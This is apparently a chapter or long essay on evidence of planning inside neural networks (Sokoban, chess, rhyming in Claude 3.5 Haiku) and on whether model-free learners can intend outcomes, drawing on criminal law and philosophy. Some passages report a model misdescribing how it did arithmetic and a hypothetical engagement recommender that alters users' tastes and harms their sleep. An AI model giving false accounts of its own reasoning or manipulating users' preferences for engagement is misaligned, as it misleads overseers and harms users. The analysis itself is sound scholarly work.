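*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the planning mechanism in a Sokoban network that also learned by model-free training. Certain groups of activations, called path channels, store future moves. The connections between these channels encode how each action changes position, so a planned move to the right extends the route to the next square on the right. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.

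This comes close to planning in the ordinary sense. The network's connections contain part of a transition model, although nobody supplied one, and the network drops routes that are blocked according to that model. If Butlin is right that searching forward through a model makes it possible to act for reasons, this network is a reasonable candidate for doing so.

Sokoban suits such a mechanism unusually well because the network's activations have the same grid layout as the board and each move changes only neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a second game and in a network of a different design. They leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

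### Looking ahead in chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without any explicit search. They used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers). It learned to predict the chance of winning after a given move, as estimated by Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches. They trained it on 15.3 billion of these estimates, taken from 10 million games. To play, the network scored every legal move and chose the one with the highest score.

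The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorized positions can't explain this score. But a network can estimate value well without looking ahead, and the study measured the network's play rather than its internal workings.

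The network had a weakness typical of cached values. Stockfish rated every forced win at 100%, whether checkmate was three moves away or five, so the network sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to finish the game. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked almost certain to win, so the ratings reflect a little help from a planner.

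*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the inside of a different network, the one used by Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines it with search. The researchers studied the network without the search, though it had learned from the results of searches by an earlier version.

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter when it chooses the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this on 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then copied the network's activations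 for one square from the altered position into the original.

Copying the square of the third move, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average effect would lower a 50% probability of the correct move to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, would on average lower it only to about 37%.

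They also found a single number that controls how much information flows from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the 4,095 other numbers in the same part of the network to zero had a much smaller effect. Other parts of the network follow the moves of particular pieces. For example, blocking information about what a rook on h4 could do next often made the network much less likely to find the knight move, even though the rook was not there yet.

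A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random connections.

These results show look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a planner would. In 83% of the puzzles, Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, usually because Black was capturing a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles.

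Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the tests on puzzles that the same network gets wrong. They read which move the network favoured at each layer by treating that layer as if it were the last. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output did not. Look-ahead was working in these puzzles too. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and interfering with the same single number again made the correct move less likely.

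Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Its late layers increasingly favour safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set, the same change let it solve 519 puzzles it had previously failed and made it fail 129 it had previously solved.

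A bad move doesn't show that a network failed to look ahead. Researchers also can't predict a move just by finding look-ahead inside the network, because something else may override it. Similarly, when the volunteers in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment were rushed, they pressed the old key despite knowing the new one.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, writes rhyming couplets. It found that the model sometimes chooses the rhyme before it starts the second line, instead of improvising most of the line and looking for a rhyme at the end.

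Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They looked for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

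The words in between changed as well. The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which leads naturally to "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts an early representation of a future word as planning only if it has this kind of influence on the words that lead up to it. Otherwise the model might just have stored the required sound until the end of the line.

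Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is selective. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the texts they tried. The model may not always plan, or the method may miss some of its plans.

Later work with open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, has had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) probed models for information about the rhyme at the line break. In each of two model families, only the largest model clearly had more of this information there than at later positions. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme of the second, but only in the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters.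 When the researchers kept the words the model had written before the new rhyme but stopped altering the features, the model went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. This suggests that those words had done little to prepare for the new rhyme.

The most direct challenge is *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), which tested small open models on 8,640 composed lines and found that changing the activity at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The models may have improvised. They may have been too small to plan, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger. They may also have planned in a form that the features missed, but a further test without features found nothing at the line break either.

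The same study weakens one of the original arguments. Lindsey and colleagues had found that their intervention worked only at the line break, which seemed to be where the model planned. The small models also had one position where interventions worked, but it was the position where a change in any direction had the most influence. An effect confined to one position is therefore not enough to show planning.

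Some of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. *What's the plan?* looks for a model representing the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, and for later words that make the rhyme easier to reach. The last word of the first line already contains that sound, so a model can represent it there without having chosen a word to end the next line.

Even the "rabbit" result may fall short of planning in the strict sense. A goal-conditioned policy can pursue a goal without predicting where its actions lead. The "rabbit" features could serve as the goal, and "like" could be the learned response to that goal at that point in the line. The model would then represent an outcome and steer towards it without necessarily comparing where different next words would lead.

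### Look-ahead or stored rules?

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still deny that the networks plan. The networks may have learned a very large number of situation-specific rules that together look like foresight.

Networks learn some things this way. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the sum is near 92. Another part stores the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had carried the 1, the method people learn at school. A model's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence of what the network did.

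A chess rule could work the same way, recommending a knight move to g6 whenever a capture there would leave a rook free to give mate on h4. The rule would use information about h4, so changing the activations for h4 would disrupt the rule just as it would disrupt look-ahead. A probe could learn to read the rook's move from the pattern that triggers the rule. Jenner and colleagues' results from copying activations and from the probe are therefore consistent with either look-ahead or such a rule.

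The result about blocked rook moves is harder for the sceptic to explain. The same parts of the network handle rook moves in thousands of puzzles, and they matter for a rook that has not yet reached its square. That looks more like a general way of working out what a piece could do next. If the sceptic calls this a rule too, then the "rules" are pieces of a transition model, and little disagreement remains.

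An experimenter could separate the two readings by changing how the network represents one consequence of an action and leaving everything else alone. For example, the connections in a Sokoban network that represent a push to the right could be altered so that the push seems to move the box two squares instead of one. A planner would then choose new routes wherever such a push mattered, including in levels it had never seen, and its mistakes would be the ones that follow from the false belief. A network with separate rules for separate situations has no single place to make this change, so altering one rule would spoil some choices and leave the rest as they were. Taufeeque and colleagues have identified connections of the kind this test would need.

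Existing tests don't show that the chess network compares lines of play. An experimenter could test this by making the outcome of the network's favoured line look worse to it. If the network switched to the second-best line, that would be evidence that it compares lines.

Networks can also be tested for planning in unfamiliar situations, without examining their internals, though this test is weaker. Guez and colleagues' best Sokoban network, trained on levels with four boxes, lost only 3.5% in performance on levels with seven. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used unusual positions and variants of the game to test a network that had learned chess by imitation. The network followed the rules of movement even in positions very unlike its training data, which is evidence against simple memorisation. But it adapted its strategy only partly, and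 less well than programs that search.

The evidence that networks do more than apply stored rules is strongest for Sokoban, where the same connections extend and erase routes in different levels. For chess, the evidence supports look-ahead in difficult positions but not yet search among alternatives. For language models, it supports the view that some larger models choose a rhyme early, but improvisation remains a good explanation for small models.

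A network can also combine look-ahead with learned rules of thumb. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal model of the board but still relies on brittle rules of thumb for many predictions. In such a network, one move may come from look-ahead and the next from a stored preference, so we have to ask of each move whether the network planned it. When Leela's chess network misses a checkmate that an earlier layer had found, look-ahead has produced the winning sacrifice, but a learned preference for safety has produced the move it plays.

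## Can a system that does not foresee outcomes intend them?

Whether a chess network meant to play a move matters little. But when a person causes a death or a large financial loss, courts and most people judging the act ask what the person was trying to do and what they knew. These questions are hard to answer for a system that acts from stored values or a learned policy without predicting the results of its actions.

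### Aiming, knowing and taking a risk

Barrett tried to free his friends from prison by exploding a bomb against the wall, and the explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby. Duff uses the case in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* to separate aim from foresight. Barrett aimed to make a hole in the wall. Even if he was sure people would die, he did not plant the bomb in order to kill them, and his plan would have worked just as well if everyone had survived. The court still convicted him of murder, on the grounds that he must have known the bomb was likely to kill.

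An assassin who fires from a great distance may be trying to kill her victim even though she expects to miss. If she hits him, she has killed him on purpose. Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that people could attempt unlikely murders with impunity if the law required them to expect success.

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute wrote and many US states have adapted, distinguishes four states of mind. A person causes a result purposely if causing it is her "conscious object", and knowingly if she is aware that her conduct is practically certain to cause it. She is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if she should be aware of such a risk. In English law, by contrast, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death that was not his aim, but only if the death was virtually certain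 and he realized this.

One reason to keep these questions apart is that people generally deserve more blame for harm they aim at than for harm they merely risk. Another is that some acts are wrong only because of their aim. Traders may cancel their orders, for example, but they commit an offence if they try to mislead the market by placing orders they intend to cancel. This law is hard to enforce when an algorithm places the orders and nobody can say what it intends.

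In ethics, the distinction affects what a person has to answer for. Duff holds that people must answer for the effects they aim at, and for expected side effects that are a reason not to act. For example, someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows she will leave footprints, but she has to justify them only if there is a reason to leave the snow unmarked.

### Duff's two tests

According to Duff, a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she meets three conditions:

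1. She wants the result.
2. She believes that her action might bring it about.
3. She acts as she does because of that want and that belief.

"Want" is used broadly here, so a patient wants a painful operation if she wants it because it will cure her. "Because" is used fairly strictly, to mean that the person would not have acted this way without the want and the belief, and that she would have chosen another action if she had thought it a much more efficient way to get the result.

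Duff also offers a test of failure, which is whether the person would consider the action a failure if the result had not occurred. Suppose a tutor gives a bad essay the low mark it deserves. He expects the mark to hurt the student and is pleased, because she has annoyed him all term. If she turns out not to mind, and he still regards his action as a success because he marked the essay fairly, he did not intend to hurt her.

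The test has to use what the person believed when she acted. A woman writes a letter asking for money and pretends to be a poor widow. The recipient sees through the lie but sends money anyway. The writer gets what she wanted without deceiving anyone, but she still intended to deceive, because she thought the letter would fail unless the recipient believed it.

### Reward as desire, training as belief

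Nothing in Duff's conditions explicitly requires planning. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, use this to argue that model-free learners can have intentions. (System 1 is a name for fast, automatic thinking, though psychologists dispute whether it is a separate system.) Their argument matches a feature of the learner to each condition:

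1. If the learner gets more reward for one outcome than for others, we can say that it desires that outcome.
2. During training, one action brings about the outcome more often than another, so training makes that action more likely. This stands in for the belief that the action might bring about the outcome.
3. After training, the learner acts on the policy that this experience produced. This stands in for acting because of the desire and belief.

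The comparison between reward and desire is weakest for a policy that has finished training. Reward adjusts a policy during training, but the finished policy may receive no reward and contain no prediction of it. The AI researcher Alex Turner made this objection in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. The CoinRun agents, for example, ran past a misplaced coin even though the coin had been their only source of reward. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, conclude that such an agent did not intend to get the coin, because it continued to the end of the level even when the coin was right in front of it.

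A defender can reply that many learners store estimates of future reward and choose the action with the highest one. Such a learner uses these estimates whenever it acts, so it is not too strange to say that it wants more reward. But this reply doesn't cover a policy that links situations to actions without any estimates, or show that the lever-pressing learner wants sucrose. Another reply is that a sufficiently capable system might learn what its reward depends on and start to pursue it. That could happen, but we would need evidence from the system's behaviour or internal workings to infer such a desire, because knowing what its engineers rewarded isn't enough.

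Ashton and Franklin concede that they may be "stretching belief too far". A model-free learner has no model from which to work out whether the outcome is possible in its present situation. The concession is right about specific outcomes, since the learner's value of 9 for the lever does not represent sucrose, but it is less clearly needed for reward. Duff requires only a belief that the action might bring about the result, and the learner has an estimate of how much reward pressing brings. At most, then, it meets the belief condition for reward but not for sucrose.

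The last step is the hardest to defend, because Ashton and Franklin do not use Duff's account of "because". Someone pressing because she wanted sucrose would stop once it became worthless to her. The learner's failure in the devaluation test shows that it keeps pressing until new experience lowers the value it has stored for pressing, and a policy that no longer learns never stops pressing. The learner came to press through past rewards, and its pressing does not depend on what is rewarding now.

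Ashton and Franklin suggest that model-free agents may count as intentional only when considered together with their training environment. This fits the evidence better, since training responds to which actions bring reward. But training may have ended long before the harmful act, and Ashton had earlier required that an actor intend the result when acting. The suggestion also implies that the CoinRun agent, taken together with its training, was aiming at the coin it ran past. A prosecutor who needs to know what the agent was doing when it caused harm would learn more from the trained agent's behaviour than from its training.

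### Attitudes, habits and sleepwalkers

Ashton and Franklin also cite a definition from psychology, which Quillien and German proposed in 2021 to capture how ordinary people use the word "intentionally". On this definition, an agent intended a result if its attitude towards the result caused the result. Planning and foresight are not part of the definition, so a learner could meet it if the learner's stored values count as attitudes.

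In this short form, the definition is too broad. It would count Davidson's nervous climber as letting go on purpose, since his wish to be rid of the other man caused his hold to loosen. The definition seems to need a condition about what the agent believed or how it guided its action, and a condition about belief is hard for a model-free learner to meet.

The philosopher Markus Schlosser argues that automatic actions can be intentional, as people's habits arguably are. According to Ashton and Franklin, he thinks the intention that starts and guides an action need not be conscious, as long as the person could become conscious of it. But he also requires the person to have had a relevant conscious intention, either when she acted or earlier. This helps explain how someone can lock her front door intentionally while thinking about something else. It does not support the claim that the lever-pressing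 learner has intentions, because there is no reason to think it ever had a conscious one.

In criminal law, a person who harms someone without awareness, for example while asleep, may have a defence of automatism. Ashton and Franklin consider whether the same idea would rule out intention in model-free agents. The *Model Penal Code* excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep from voluntary acts, along with any other movement that is not the product of the actor's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". This wording seems to treat habitual acts as voluntary, so the commuter who drives past the shop could not plead automatism.

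The comparison with machines doesn't settle much. A learned response is more like the commuter's driving than like a convulsion, because it depends on the learner's own past actions. But the defence exists for people who are usually aware of what they do and on one occasion were not. If a learner is never aware of anything, it makes little sense to excuse one of its actions for lack of awareness. Even when an act is voluntary, whether the person had a purpose or knew what would follow is a separate question under the Code.

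### Definitions that use a causal model

Some computer scientists define intention in terms of causal models, which represent how changing one thing would affect others. Ward and colleagues build on a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Their basic idea is that a person intends a result if she would have no reason to prefer her action once the result was guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow without water, she would be just as happy to leave them alone, so she intends them to grow. In symbols:

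U(action) ≤ U(alternative, with the result guaranteed)

Here U is the total benefit the agent can expect, and the inequality must hold for at least one available alternative. The result may be a set of outcomes, as when someone gives to charity both to help people and to impress her friends, and would not give for either reason alone. To exclude side effects, Ward and colleagues require that no smaller set would meet this condition.

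On a revised version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends only results that it believes it can influence. The revision is meant to correct a mistake in the earlier definition. Suppose a recommender, the program that chooses what a video app shows, gains most when a viewer happens to fall asleep with the app running. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, but the earlier definition implies that it intends viewing only when the viewer is asleep, because that is its best possible outcome.

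The definition depends on what the agent believes its actions cause, so it requires the agent to have its own causal model, which the model-free learner lacks. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition that needs only the observer's model. The observer guarantees the result and checks whether the agent then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always adapts optimally and chooses a policy only when it is strictly better than the alternatives, but few real systems meet these conditions.

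Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on the language model GPT-4. A user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended to get an ambulance to the user.

Another case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. A good test has to guarantee the result without giving the system another reason to change its behaviour. This is difficult with language models because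 the observer usually tells them that the result is guaranteed.

### A recommender that changes its users' tastes

These tests can give different results for a recommender with a longer effect on its users. Suppose it learns by a model-free method and its reward is the minutes people watch. On the first day it can show either a documentary, which users already like, or gossip clips. If it shows the documentary, people watch for 60 minutes that day and 60 the next. If it shows the clips, they watch for only 40 minutes but develop a taste for gossip, so they watch for 100 minutes the next day. People who watch the clips also sleep badly, which has no effect on how much they watch.

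With a discount factor of 0.9, the documentary is worth 60 + 0.9 × 60 = 114 and the clips are worth 40 + 0.9 × 100 = 130. The recommender learns these two values, neither of which represents people's tastes, and shows the clips. Even so, it shows them because they change people's tastes, in the sense that it would have learned to show the documentary if tastes had stayed the same.

To apply Ward and colleagues' test, suppose that users will develop the taste for gossip whatever they watch on the first day. The documentary is then worth 60 + 0.9 × 100 = 150, more than the clips. If engineers retrained the recommender, it would switch to the documentary, so the recommender together with its training intends the change in taste. Without retraining, its values would stay at 114 for the documentary and 130 for the clips, and it would go on showing clips, so the trained recommender alone intends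 nothing by this test. Guaranteeing the bad sleep would change neither value, so the bad sleep is a side effect in both cases.

Ashton and Franklin reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They hold that whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means, so a recommender built to maximise engagement might intend to alter its users' preferences if this is necessary for the engagement it achieves. They accept that someone outside the system has to work out what the means are.

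For agents that store values, they also suggest testing for disappointment. Suppose the clips fail to change anyone's taste and people watch for only 60 minutes the next day. The recommender had predicted 100, so if it is still learning, it registers an error of −40. If tastes stay the same but a storm keeps people at home watching for 100 minutes, it registers no error. Its disappointment depends on the minutes watched, not on whether tastes changed. The writer of the fraudulent letter intended to deceive because she thought she had to, and the recommender has no comparable thought about changing tastes.

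| Test | More viewing | Change in taste | Lost sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duff's three conditions, trained recommender | no, since its choice does not depend on what it now wants | no | no |
| Disappointment, while it is still learning | yes | no | no |
| Ashton and Franklin, recommender with its training | yes | yes, as a means | no |
| Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, trained recommender | no | no | no |
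| The same test, with retraining | yes | yes | no |
| Does the recommender know the result will follow? | at most, that clips bring more reward | no | no |

On the broader tests, the recommender aims to change people's tastes without knowing that it does so. Unlike the assassin, who lacked only certainty, it has no information that changing tastes is possible. A recommender that planned with an accurate model of its users could predict both the change in taste and the lost sleep. It would show the clips partly to change tastes and would expect the lost sleep without aiming at it, much as Barrett may have expected the deaths. Whether such a prediction counts as awareness in the Code's sense is a separate question.

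The company that runs the recommender may know about effects that the recommender does not predict. If the company's researchers find that the clips keep people awake and it goes on showing them, the company knows about the lost sleep without wanting it. If it only suspects this and carries on, it may be reckless. Choosing a learner that predicts nothing and then avoiding looking at the effects may not protect the company, because, as Ashton notes, courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

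He also describes a case in which a court considered the programmer's knowledge rather than the program's. B2C2, a company, used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Its programmer had set a fallback price for when the program had no market data. Months later, a fault at the exchange caused trades at about 250 times the normal rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake B2C2 should have known about. Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and found no proof that he expected anyone to accept the price only by mistake. This approach suits a program that always does what its author specified, but is less helpful when the author chose only the reward and the program learned how to earn it.

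### Responsibility without a choice of aims

A system that intended harm might still not deserve blame. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that no agent built on reinforcement learning is truly morally responsible for what it does. His argument starts from the reward function, which designers set for a machine and biology sets for an animal. An agent that gets more reward for cheese than for grapes will choose grapes only by accident or out of ignorance. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard by which it learns. An agent with a bad reward function likewise can't learn to prefer good actions, so Sripada thinks it would be wrong to blame it for bad ones.

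He argues that making the agent more sophisticated doesn't help. Random choices would only make it less predictable. If it could learn a new reward function, it would need some higher standard for choosing one, and it would not have chosen that standard. An agent that could reason about morality would act on its conclusions only if its reward function already favoured doing so.

Sripada's argument applies whether or not the agent plans. A planner with a bad reward function can foresee exactly whom it will hurt, but it is no freer to want something else than a system that doesn't plan. If Sripada is right, foresight helps show that a system intended harm, but it doesn't make the system blameworthy.

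There are two reasons to doubt Sripada's argument. First, he assumes that a competent agent acts in ways that serve its reward function, but the CoinRun agents competently ran to the end of the level when the reward lay elsewhere. Their reward function did not fix what they learned to pursue, though they didn't choose it either. Second, he relies on the intuition that the agent with the bad reward function is not to blame. The many philosophers who think people can be responsible for acting on their deepest concerns without having chosen them need not share that intuition. Sripada accepts that the same conclusion would follow for people if human choice works by reinforcement learning, and he regards whether it does as an open empirical question.
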